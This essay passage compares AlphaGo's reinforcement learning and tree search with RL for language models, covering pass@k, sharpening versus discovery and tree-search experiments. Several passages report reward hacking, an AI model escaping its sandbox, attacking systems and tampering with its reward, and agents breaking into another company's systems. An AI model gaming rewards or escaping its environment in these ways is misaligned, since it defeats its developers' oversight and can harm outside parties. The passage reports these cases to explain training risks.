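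By October 2026 the runs had grown much larger. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on the open models of the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes training steps with 1,568 prompts and 16 attempts at each. That is about 25,000 attempts per step, 49 times as many as in R1-Zero's training, and each attempt is between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens long. In 51 steps, a model makes as many attempts as AlphaGo played games in its whole self-play stage. For the larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, generating the attempts took 43.8% of the computing used for reinforcement learning, adjusting the network took 43.5%, and grading took 12.7%. These percentages don't show how much computing reinforcement learning took compared with pretraining.

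OpenAI and Anthropic publish less about their methods, but both companies wrote about interruptions to their reinforcement learning in August 2026, and their accounts show how much depends on it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had paused this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and was holding back its largest planned run. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking skills, and there were early signs that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might have similarly dangerous abilities. OpenAI wanted to secure its training environments and extend its monitoring before continuing. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and had delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

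Anthropic's pause was narrower. The company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and had since resumed most of this training. An environment is a task with its tools and scoring, and it serves the same role as the board and rules did for AlphaGo. Anthropic had been producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults, including broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

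So at least four developers use reinforcement learning as a major part of making general models, and two of the leading laboratories consider a halt to it serious enough to announce. Gemini's developers very plausibly use it heavily too. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names its algorithm in these accounts, and the accounts don't trace the training to AlphaGo.

### Is it the same kind of learning?

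Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued in 2024 that training on human ratings is barely reinforcement learning, using AlphaGo as his example. Training AlphaGo that way would have meant asking people which of two board positions they preferred, training a network to predict their preferences, and having the program play for positions that the network rated highly. He did not think the resulting program could have beaten the best players.

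Karpathy's description is too strong as a definition, because the formula at the start of this section applies whether the reward comes from the rules of Go or from a network. But he was right that the source of the reward matters. When DeepSeek trained a model against its learned reward for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming problems. The model had learned to score well in ways that had little to do with being useful, a problem known as reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final stage, whereas R1-Zero had trained on checkable answers for 10,400 steps. Developers have to stop training on a learned reward before the model starts raising its score at the expense of usefulness, but a program can keep training to win at Go indefinitely because winning is the whole aim.

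The learned reward in R1 was also based less directly on human judgment than the term "human preferences" suggests, because DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, compared the pairs of answers used to train the helpfulness network.

Much of Karpathy's objection does not apply when rewards can be verified. Whether a number matches the known solution is a matter of fact, like who won a game, and R1-Zero's long training run shows that a model can keep improving against such a reward. But only some tasks are suitable. DeepSeek used mathematics questions with definite answers, programming problems with tests, multiple-choice science questions and logic puzzles. It left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to check, and said that dependable rewards are hard to construct for writing.

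Even a checkable reward is usually a stand-in for what the developers want. A model can pick the right option in a multiple-choice question for a bad reason, or write a program that passes a set of tests but doesn't work in general. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had started to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code, including on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic later deliberately trained another model in 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulated tests, that model broke out of its restricted computing environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It had misbehaved less before this training. Fortune (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had named their reinforcement-learning environments as one source of their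 models' misconduct that summer. AlphaGo could not have gone wrong in this way because it could get its reward only by winning.

Verifiable rewards thus bring language-model training closer to AlphaGo than human ratings did. The distance to AlphaZero is greater, as the table shows.

| | AlphaGo's self-play stage | AlphaZero | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Policy trained on human games | Random play | Model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens |
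| Reward | Win or loss | Win, draw or loss | Correct answer in the right format |
| What the policy learns from | The result of the game | The outcome of a search at each move | The result of each answer, compared with the rest of its group |
| Opponent | Earlier versions of itself | Itself | None |
| Search during training | No | Yes | No |

DeepSeek tried tree search too but gave it up, so credit assignment is still a problem in R1-Zero's training, where a single reward may have to cover tens of thousands of tokens. Developers are looking for ways around this, and Xiaomi says it enlarged its grader to give the model more detailed feedback. Some developers have also experimented with opponents for language models, but standard training doesn't use them.

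The pretrained start may be the most important difference, because GRPO could not work without it. AlphaZero could begin with random moves because even a random game of Go ends with a winner. A language model that picked tokens at random would practically never solve a mathematics problem, so all the answers in each group would be wrong and their advantages would be zero. DeepSeek's base model answered AIME questions correctly 15.6% of the time on average. A model with that chance of solving a particular question will get at least one right answer in 16 attempts about 93% of the time.

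DeepSeek attributes those first right answers to pretraining on a lot of mathematics and code, including many worked solutions. It also found that some web pages in the data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. So R1-Zero learned without human examples only in its last phase of training, and researchers disagree about whether that phase gave it new abilities or made it better at using those it already had.

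## Whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities

In Go, reinforcement learning combined with search enabled a program to go beyond the human games it had learned from. The best-known example is AlphaGo's move 37. The move had a probability of about 1 in 10,000 under AlphaGo's model of human play, but AlphaGo chose it using search guided partly by a value network trained on self-play games.

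By the same standard, it would be discovery if reinforcement learning led a language model to correct answers that it almost never produced before. The more modest possibility is sharpening, in which training only increases how often the model gives answers it could already produce.

A higher test score doesn't show whether reinforcement learning gave a model a new ability or made it use an existing one more often. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that an answer the model could already reach, but rarely gave, can become frequent and greatly improve a benchmark result. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) explains that if most of the gains come from this kind of sharpening, further training will eventually level off at a limit set by pretraining, and developers might get similar gains just by choosing better among the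 answers a model already gives.

### Pass@k

To separate sharpening from discovery, researchers usually give a model many attempts at each problem, both before and after the training. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Because $p$ is unknown in practice, researchers sample $n$ answers to each problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the probability that $k$ answers chosen at random from the $n$ include at least one correct one, which is $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. They then average this probability over all the problems in the test.

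Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves each of ten problems 2% of the time. After training, it always solves six of them and never solves the other four.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 18% | 60% |
| 46 | 61% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

With one attempt, the trained model looks thirty times better. With 46 or more attempts, the base model is ahead, because after training the model can no longer solve four of the problems. If the training had led to discovery, the trained model would solve problems that the base model missed even with many attempts.

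The number of tries to allow, k, is a matter of choice. A language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so no answer is impossible, and even a program that picked tokens at random would eventually write a correct proof. Whether AlphaGo's model of human play could have produced Move 37 also depends on the number of tries. It would have had a 2.5% chance of suggesting the move at least once in 256 tries, but a 63% chance in 10,000. The system also had to recognise that the move was good, a step that pass@k leaves out by assuming a perfect checker.

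### The evidence for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics they tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model from Meta with 8 billion. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

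The team itself also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and tested it on new problems. The share of problems it solved in one attempt rose from 10.2% to 25.1% after 150 training steps and 28.3% after 450. The share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 68.3% and then 63.9% over the same steps. Between steps 150 and 450, the model therefore gained little single-attempt accuracy but lost more of the problems it could solve in 256 attempts.

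The same team's comparison of six reinforcement-learning algorithms showed much less sign of a loss. On the same test, three of the six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts, and three scored slightly lower. On an easier test, MATH500, all six scored slightly higher. Training in these runs more than doubled the score for a single attempt but hardly changed the score for 256. That fits sharpening well, but it doesn't show that training narrows what a model can do.

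The lists of solved problems are more direct evidence. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the mathematics exam that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, a base model solved 23 when given many attempts. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed, which is the only problem in either list that might show a new ability.

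Yue and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning needs a pretrained model to start from but is also limited by it. A model that departs far from the kinds of answers it learned in pretraining mostly writes nonsense, which earns no reward, so the training pushes it back towards those kinds of answers.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that the losses were concentrated on problems the base model rarely solves. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem and makes eight attempts, all eight fail 85% of the time. When that happens, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from that problem, but training on other problems still changes the network and can make a correct solution even less likely.

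Yue and colleagues did find one kind of training that clearly expanded the range of problems a model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every number of attempts, which shows that pass@k can detect such an expansion. The result doesn't show where R1's own ability came from, since R1 had much more pretrained knowledge and had also gone through reinforcement learning.

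### Lucky answers and longer training

One criticism of pass@k is that it counts lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times, as many attempts as Yue and colleagues allowed on this exam, would get about 64% of the problems right at least once. A base model could therefore appear to have a wide range of abilities just by guessing a lot. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) notes that studies which also check the reasoning have been more favourable to reinforcement learning.

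Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had solved 25 such problems and had at least one valid solution for 24 of them. On AIME, after they removed problems that a model could guess, it had a valid solution for five out of six, leaving aside one unclear case. These samples are small, but the programming results show the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. So guessing probably inflates the base models' scores somewhat without explaining the whole pattern.

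Another objection to pass@k is that it doesn't measure what most users care about. Someone who asks a question once gets one answer, and a model that is right once in 256 attempts is useful only to a person who can tell which attempt was right. This is a good reason to prefer the trained model for ordinary use, but it has less bearing on whether the training created an ability. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) defends pass@k as a way to study that narrower question. Gains that persist at a large $k$ remain the clearest practical sign that a model has found new ways of reasoning, though they don't prove it.

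The experiments may also have been too short. Yue and colleagues' model generated about 460,000 answers over 450 training steps, while R1-Zero generated more than five million during its training. Liu and colleagues tested longer training in a 2025 project, ProRL. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), they found that the model's reach kept expanding on some difficult programming tasks and some tasks unlike those it had trained on, but levelled off on others. This contradicts the claim that reinforcement learning can never extend a model's reach. However, adding steps is not always enough, since in Yue and colleagues' run it worsened the results at 256 attempts.

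*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) has evidence for both views. A model with 1.5 billion parameters got 29 school-level problems wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, but the original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. When the researchers resumed training after progress seemed to have stopped and continued for 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The paper concludes that short training mostly brings out abilities the model already has, partly by teaching it to format its answers, while long training can add modest improvements in reasoning.

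### Does it change when models use tools?

Base models can already solve mathematics and coding problems, perhaps because pretraining data contains a great deal of both. Agents, which are models that take a series of actions with software tools, have to do things that are much less common in ordinary text, so reinforcement learning might add more to their abilities.

In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026), Oh, Zeng and colleagues tested this on 14 pairs of open models, each a base model and its finished version, from four families and with up to 35 billion parameters. They gave the base models simple instructions and a program that was lenient about how they called tools. The largest gap they highlight was for a 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, Google's open model, on WebShop, a simulated online shop. With 128 attempts, the base model completed more than 85% of the tasks and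 the finished model completed 56%. The base model was already ahead after about three attempts.

The authors sorted the tasks by how often each model completed them:

| WebShop tasks, 128 attempts each | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Completed every time | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Completed sometimes | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never completed | 12.4% | 44.0% |

This resembles the example of the ten problems, but it overstates the effect of reinforcement learning alone. The finished models had also gone through other kinds of post-training, and Oh and colleagues turned off the mode in which the models reason at length before acting. In a cleaner test, the team used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place. With the PPO algorithm, the model's success rate rose from 20.7% to 46.5% when it had one attempt at each puzzle,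 but fell from 76.6% to 55.0% when it had 128 attempts.

At least part of that loss came from how the model explored during training. When the team made the model's choices more random on puzzles it kept failing and less random on those it had mastered, it reached 61.1% with one attempt and 69.7% with 128. Both scores were higher than with ordinary PPO, but the second was still below the starting model's 76.6%.

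Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, reached the opposite conclusion for one type of task. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 questions that required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality, the trained model answered 81 when given 64 attempts and the starting model answered 77, a gain of five questions and a loss of one. With a single attempt, the trained model was slightly worse, at 33.5% compared with 36.3%. Its advantage therefore appeared only as the number of attempts grew, whereas sharpening would produce an advantage at one attempt that shrank with more.

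This evidence is interesting but weak. On 100 mathematics problems that were not part of the training, the trained model solved three that the starting model had missed and missed three that it had solved, so results on a few problems can change without any relevant training. A model with a 1% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt will also fail all 64 attempts about 53% of the time, so the starting model could easily have been able to answer some of the five new questions. The paper attributes the gain to a shift towards search strategies that the model already used, especially those that helped it reason correctly about what it had found.

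That explanation needn't rule out discovery, because a new solution can consist of familiar steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning produces new abilities by making a model better at simple subtasks until it can complete chains of them that it could not complete before. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 20% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 3,100 attempts and has an 8% chance of solving it at least once in 256. If training on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 59% of the time, so in practice it has discovered a solution by getting better at steps it could already sometimes do.

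The argument depends on the model getting rewards for the steps, or for easier problems that use them. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a formal result that no algorithm of this family can make progress if the model cannot produce any correct answers. Cai and colleagues got round this by using solutions from a stronger model. They found problems that a model could not solve in 256 attempts, or only barely could, and trained it on the stronger model's solutions to 20 of them before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. Across five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average score with 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The stronger model's solutions seem to have taught the models things they could not learn from the reward alone.

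Together, these studies support sharpening as the main effect of ordinary reinforcement learning, with some discovery near the limit of what a model can already do. But the studies all used small or medium-sized open models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters and often from the Qwen family, and most of the training runs were short. Oh and colleagues found that larger models fell behind their base versions after fewer attempts, which suggests that size alone won't solve the problem, though their largest model was still much smaller than R1-Zero. Outsiders generally can't repeat the comparison on the leading commercial systems because the companies don't release the base models. New mathematical results from general models show that those systems can go beyond known answers, but not whether reinforcement learning or pretraining made this possible.

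### How much information an outcome reward carries

There is also a theoretical reason to expect sharpening. An outcome reward depends only on whether the whole attempt was right, so it provides very little information for the amount of work involved. Karpathy has criticised outcome rewards for this reason, and Dwarkesh Patel and Eric Jang worked through the argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2026.

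Patel's example was an untrained model continuing the phrase "The sky is". In ordinary pretraining, the text supplies the next word, "blue", and training adjusts the model towards it directly. With reinforcement learning, the model has to guess. If it has 100,000 tokens to choose from, it will need roughly 100,000 guesses to find "blue", and each failure rules out only one wrong answer. Jang added that a model with no chance of producing the word would never get a training signal.

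Information theory puts this in bits, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in learning whether it was right is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Seeing the correct answer instead provides $-\log_2 p$ bits.

| Chance of success | Learning whether an attempt was right | Seeing the correct answer |
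|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 1 in 50 | 0.14 bits | 5.6 bits |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0015 bits | 13.3 bits |

A reward is thus least informative on the problems where a model most needs to learn something new. If a correct answer were as unlikely as move 37, with one chance in 10,000, it would take nearly 700 attempts on average to get one bit of information from the reward.

Even a large reinforcement learning run provides little information about which answers are correct. R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers during training, so marking them right or wrong gave its 671-billion-parameter network at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. Training on so little information is more likely to have selected among habits the model already had than to have specified many new ones.

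This doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities, because the bits measure only the information the checker provides. The model writes the attempts itself, and if one contains a new line of reasoning that works, marking it correct once makes thousands of tokens of that reasoning more likely.

The shortage also matters less when a developer can generate thousands of attempts at every step. Pretraining helps even more, because it raises the model's initial success rate. DeepSeek's base model solves AIME problems 15.6% of the time on average, and at that rate each verdict carries about 0.62 bits, more than 400 times as much as at a success rate of one in 10,000. Developers can also choose problems that the model solves about half the time, where each verdict carries a full bit, and move to harder ones as it improves.

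But attempts are taking more computation. Xiaomi's run to more than 100,000 tokens each, and a yes-or-no verdict on one still carries at most one bit of information. Patel expects this to get worse as agents take on jobs that last for days, since the model gets no verdict until it finishes the job.

AlphaGo Zero avoided this shortage by learning from its search as well as from game results. The search produced a full set of move probabilities, which carries more information than the best move alone. Jang saw the method's main strength as that the program could always learn to play a little better, so it never had to wait for a rare success.

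## Tree search and value estimates: why the Go method is hard to use on language

Tree search gave AlphaGo Zero something to learn from every move, and several groups have tried using it with language models. Search has helped models find better answers to questions with checkable solutions, but there is little evidence that training with it produces better models than simpler methods do.

### How the search picks a move

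AlphaZero's search keeps four numbers for each move it might explore from a position. *Diversifying AI* (2023), a paper on making AlphaZero's chess more varied, lists them as the number of visits so far, the total of the value estimates those visits led to, the average of those estimates, and the probability that the network gave the move at the outset. At each step down the tree, the program takes the move with the highest score under a rule known as PUCT, which the paper credits to a 2011 article by Rosin:

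$$\text{score}(a) = Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average value found so far after move $a$ in position $s$, and $P(s,a)$ is the network's probability for the move. $N(s)$ and $N(s,a)$ are the visit counts for the position and the move. The constant $c$ sets the weight given to exploration.

Suppose $c$ is 1.5 and the search has visited a position 100 times. Move A has an average value of 0.55, a probability of 0.4 and 60 visits. Move B looks slightly worse, with an average of 0.50 and a probability of 0.3, but has only 10 visits.

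$$\text{A: } 0.55 + 1.5 \times 0.4 \times \frac{10}{61} \approx 0.65 \qquad \text{B: } 0.50 + 1.5 \times 0.3 \times \frac{10}{11} \approx 0.91$$

The program searches B next, because ten visits are weak evidence that B is worse. Each further visit to B shrinks its bonus. If B's average stayed at 0.50 and no other move took priority, the program would search B 21 times in a row and then return to A. If it found a strong reply for the opponent during one of those visits, B's average would fall and the program would leave B sooner.

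The rule depends on the program returning to the same move many times, because otherwise the counts and averages mean little. The value estimates also have to be roughly right, since $Q$ is only an average of them.

### A target for every move

When the search ends, the share of visits that each move received becomes a new set of probabilities, written $\pi$. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero's network to match these probabilities and to predict the result of the game, by making the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

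$$l = (z - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a \;+\; \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term compares the network's predicted result, $v$, with the actual result, $z$, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The second term compares the network's move probabilities, $p$, with those from the search. The last term adds a small penalty for large values of the network's parameters, $\theta$, to discourage memorising.

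In a position with three legal moves, the network might give them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The search looks further ahead and might divide its visits among them in the proportions 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The second term is then 1.39, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the network's probabilities matched those proportions. Training therefore moves probability towards the third move. This happens whether the player went on to win or lose, because $z$ doesn't appear in that term. A game of 150 moves provides 150 of these corrections but only one result.

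Eric Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that his code had a mistake for some weeks because he had misunderstood this step. His program used tree search to choose its moves against KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, but trained only on the winning side's moves. Its win rate rose to about 50% and stopped there.

Jang explained this with a simple model. Two equally strong programs play 100 games of 300 moves each, and one wins 51 of them. The extra win may have come from a single move that was better than the program's usual play. Imitating the other moves teaches the program to play as it already does. Even if training uses just the winners' moves, only one of the 15,000 examples is useful. The noise also grows roughly with the square of a game's length, because the same final result multiplies the contribution of every move.

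This is the credit assignment problem, and Jang was careful not to claim that it makes such training useless. Over millions of games, the training signal from useful moves accumulates. Subtracting a baseline also helps, as in GRPO, though GRPO's baseline can't identify which line of a long solution was good.

Search avoids the problem by correcting each move separately. Jang compared this to correcting a self-driving car that has drifted towards the edge of the road, where there is still a right way to steer no matter how the car got there.

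The suggested move isn't guaranteed to be better, though. Jang gave the example of programs that always resign when they are losing. Their training data soon contains no finished endgames, so the value network becomes less accurate at evaluating them, and the search passes those bad estimates back up the tree. The search can then recommend worse moves than the policy would have chosen alone. He suggested forbidding resignation in about 10% of games so that the training data still includes endgames played to a real result. With too few simulations, the search can also recommend a poor move by chance.

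Good value estimates are fairly easy to get in Go. Almost anyone can tell who has won when the board is nearly full, and a network quickly learns to judge these late positions. Searches that start earlier in the game reach the late positions and carry their values back, so the network gradually learns to judge the middle of the game, where it is hardest to tell who is ahead. Jang said that 50,000 random games on a small board are enough to start this process.

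### DeepSeek's failed attempt

DeepSeek tried to do the same for a language model early in its work on R1. By the standard of naming both the method and its origin, this is a well-documented case of taking a technique from AlphaGo, because *DeepSeek-R1* names AlphaGo and AlphaZero as the inspiration and describes the procedure:

1. Prompt the model to mark off the steps of its reasoning with tags, so that each step can be a point in the tree.
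2. Search for an answer to each training question with Monte Carlo tree search, guided by a value model trained beforehand.
3. Train both the language model and the value model on the questions and the answers found, then repeat.

Even as described, DeepSeek's method differs from AlphaGo Zero's. DeepSeek describes training on the answers that the search found, and doesn't mention training on the visit counts at each step, which AlphaGo Zero used as targets. The search would have supplied better examples to imitate, but not necessarily a correction for every step.

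DeepSeek blamed two problems. The space to search was far larger than in chess, and the value model was hard to train well enough.

The first problem is the number of possible continuations. A Go position has at most 361 legal moves, which over 300 moves gives about $10^{767}$ possible games. If a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single reasoning step of 256 tokens can take $10^{1280}$ forms. These totals overstate the problem a little, because nearly all of the forms are gibberish and the model gives them almost no probability, just as AlphaGo's policy gave almost no probability to most legal moves. But a great many sensible continuations remain. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each point in the tree, and found that the search could then get stuck on an approach that was better than similar ones but still not good.

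Jang pointed out that a language model asked for the next step of an argument will hardly ever write the same step twice, so nearly every branch in the tree is visited only once and its average rests on a single estimate. The PUCT rule then can't use visit counts to judge how far to trust each average, as it could with 60 visits to A and 10 to B in the example above. Jang also suspected that the rule would favour steps that are obviously correct but don't help to solve the problem.

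The value model had the same problem that had led DeepSeek to leave the value network out of GRPO. Half a solution is much harder to judge than half a game of Go, and even flawless steps can lead to a dead end. In Go, a nearly full board can be judged reliably, and that judgement can then be used to evaluate earlier positions. Written solutions have no close equivalent. DeepSeek wrote that AlphaGo's success depended on a value model that kept improving, and that it could not reproduce this with text.

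A program that searches ahead, as Go programs do, must know what position each move leads to. MuZero had to learn this for Atari games. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), points out that in written reasoning the next position is simply the old text with a new step added. A language model can therefore simulate its own text exactly, at least until it calls a tool and has to wait for the result. But it lacks a dependable way to tell whether the new position is any good.

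DeepSeek also tried a process reward model, a network that scores each step of an answer instead of only the result. This would have addressed credit assignment directly, but it was hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. Automatic labels were not reliable enough, and human labeling would not scale. The language model also learned to exploit the scorer, which then needed retraining. DeepSeek found the network useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but not worth the extra computing in large-scale reinforcement learning.

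DeepSeek cautioned that these failures don't show that the methods cannot work. It published no scores for either attempt, so outsiders can't tell whether tree search made the model worse or improved it too slowly to justify the computation. It said that tree search can improve answers when paired with a value model trained in advance. The difficulty was starting a cycle in which the model and the search improve each other.

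### Later attempts

Microsoft's rStar-Math project got such a cycle to work for mathematics at about the time DeepSeek released R1. Guan and colleagues had small models write each step with accompanying code, and reduced the number of branches by discarding steps whose code did not run. They trained the judge on pairs of better and worse steps instead of exact scores, because pairs are easier to label reliably. Over four rounds, the search produced solutions for training the next model and judge. They reported that a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH test rose from 58.8% to 90.0%, with the search running when the model answered.

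So DeepSeek's two problems don't rule out tree search, at least in a subject where code can catch many mistakes and every question has a known answer. Wei and colleagues similarly conclude from the wider literature that tree search works best when a program can reliably check the final result, as in mathematics and coding. AlphaProof's proof checker is the most reliable check of all. Wei and colleagues put typical gains in such areas at 10–40% over greedy decoding, in which the model writes one answer and always picks the most likely token. That is a weak baseline, since the search writes many attempts. On open-ended questions, an unreliable judge can steer the search toward bad answers.

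*DeepSearch* (2025) made tree search part of reinforcement learning. It divides each answer into pieces of 256 tokens and allows 16,384 tokens in all, so the tree can be about 64 pieces deep. Longer pieces leave fewer places to branch, which makes the search less likely to find a correct solution. The researchers tried lengths from 128 to 1,024 tokens and found that 256 gave the best balance of coverage, stability and computation. Because the final answers are checked, the method can calculate a value for each piece from the results of the branches that pass through it, without using a network to estimate that value.

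This is a neat answer to the credit assignment problem, but Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) say in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* that it has improved only modestly on GRPO-style training. They also cite work by Zhao and colleagues in which another tree-based method, TreePO, performed about as well as GRPO and its variants.

Zhang and colleagues think visit counts cause the difficulty. In one of their examples, a model is solving an algebra problem and the search has already explored branch A eight times. Branch B makes the same substitution in different words and reaches the same quadratic equation. Branch C uses a different identity. B and C have one visit each, so the standard rule treats them as equally unexplored, although B repeats A.

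They prove that, in an idealised case where each wrong approach comes in $m$ equivalent versions, a search that counts the versions separately will in the long run lose $m$ times as much to wrong approaches as one that counts them together. A sentence can be reworded in an almost unlimited number of ways, whereas in Go only a limited number of move orders lead to the same position.

Their remedy, LPC-MCTS, replaces the count with an estimate of how familiar an idea is. It pairs the numbers that the language model computes internally as it writes a passage with a set of random coin tosses, each recorded as +1 or −1. A small added layer learns to predict the tosses from those numbers. After seeing a passage once, the layer can reproduce its tosses exactly. As similar passages arrive with new tosses, the best it can do is predict the average of the tosses, which gets closer to zero. After $n$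 appearances, the average square of the prediction is about $1/n$, which is 1 after one appearance and 0.25 after four. The inverse of this value is an approximate count, which similar passages share even if their wording differs.

The team trained two models on mathematics problems with a code tool and tested them on five recent contests. The method without a tree was DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

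| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B, single answers | Qwen2.5-7B, with search | Qwen3-4B, single answers | Qwen3-4B, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, no tree | 21.6 | 27.5 | 52.0 | 59.7 |
| Standard tree search | 22.3 | 27.8 | 53.3 | 62.1 |
| LPC-MCTS | 24.3 | 32.8 | 54.0 | 66.5 |

With search in both training and answering, the new counts beat standard ones by 4.96 points on the first model and 4.37 on the second, a substantial gain from changing one term in the formula. But single-answer scores are a better test of whether tree search improves the model itself, and there the gains are small. Training with a standard tree added only 0.7 and 1.3 points to DAPO. LPC-MCTS did better, but other versions of DAPO, which encourage variety without building a tree, reached 23.9 and 53.8. The best tree-trained models scored 0.3 and 0.2 points higher than those.

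Most of the benefit came from searching while answering. The search had no answer key at that stage, so it rewarded branches that ended in the most common answer so far, which makes it partly a majority vote. The main results don't include an ordinary majority vote that used the same amount of computing, so some of the 6 to 8 points that standard search added to the DAPO models might have come from voting alone. But before reinforcement learning, search lowered the Qwen3-4B model's average from 30.5% to 27.4%, roughly what one would expect from Jang's argument about poor value estimates.

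Another reason to doubt that repeated counting explains everything is that the added layer stops learning once training ends, so its estimates don't change during a search. It can steer the search towards lines of reasoning that were rare in training, but it can't take into account that the current search has already tried a substitution. Using it only during search still raised accuracy by 3.8 and 2.7 points, which suggests that a general preference for unfamiliar ideas accounts for some of the improvement. The estimates were also only loosely related to meaning. After the layer had processed one branch 16 times, the count for branches with the same idea rose by 5.5%, far less than it would have with a perfect counter.

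The results on another task, answering factual questions with a search engine, fit the original explanation better. The gains over standard tree search were only 2.3 and 1.7 points. The trees for these questions averaged fewer than two effectively different first steps, compared with about four in mathematics, so there was less to gain from telling ideas apart.

Together these studies partly support DeepSeek's diagnosis. The breadth of language is an obstacle, as much because possible continuations repeat one another as because there are so many. Estimating the value of a partial answer is easier when a program can check the final answer. But none of the studies has shown the steady improvement of AlphaGo Zero, in which search and network kept improving each other from random play to a level beyond any human.

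### What current models do instead

DeepSeek could do without tree search because R1 had learned to check its work and start again within one chain of thought. R1 also reasoned at greater length on harder problems. On mathematics contests from 2024, it wrote fewer than 7,000 tokens of reasoning for simple problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest. It solved 61.8% of all the contest problems, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens.

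Extra computing alone doesn't explain the gap between GPT-4o and R1. DeepSeek had GPT-4o answer each AIME 2024 problem 64 times and took the most common answer, which raised its score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. R1 scored 79.8% with single attempts. GPT-4o's 64 attempts were independent, so the model couldn't use the mistakes in one to improve another. In a chain of thought, the model still has its first approach in context when it writes its second.

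In a chain of thought, a model can learn why an approach failed, for example that the problem has no even solutions, and use that in everything it writes afterwards. This is one advantage over AlphaZero's search, which passes only numbers between branches, so a failed branch in Go just lowers an average further up the tree.

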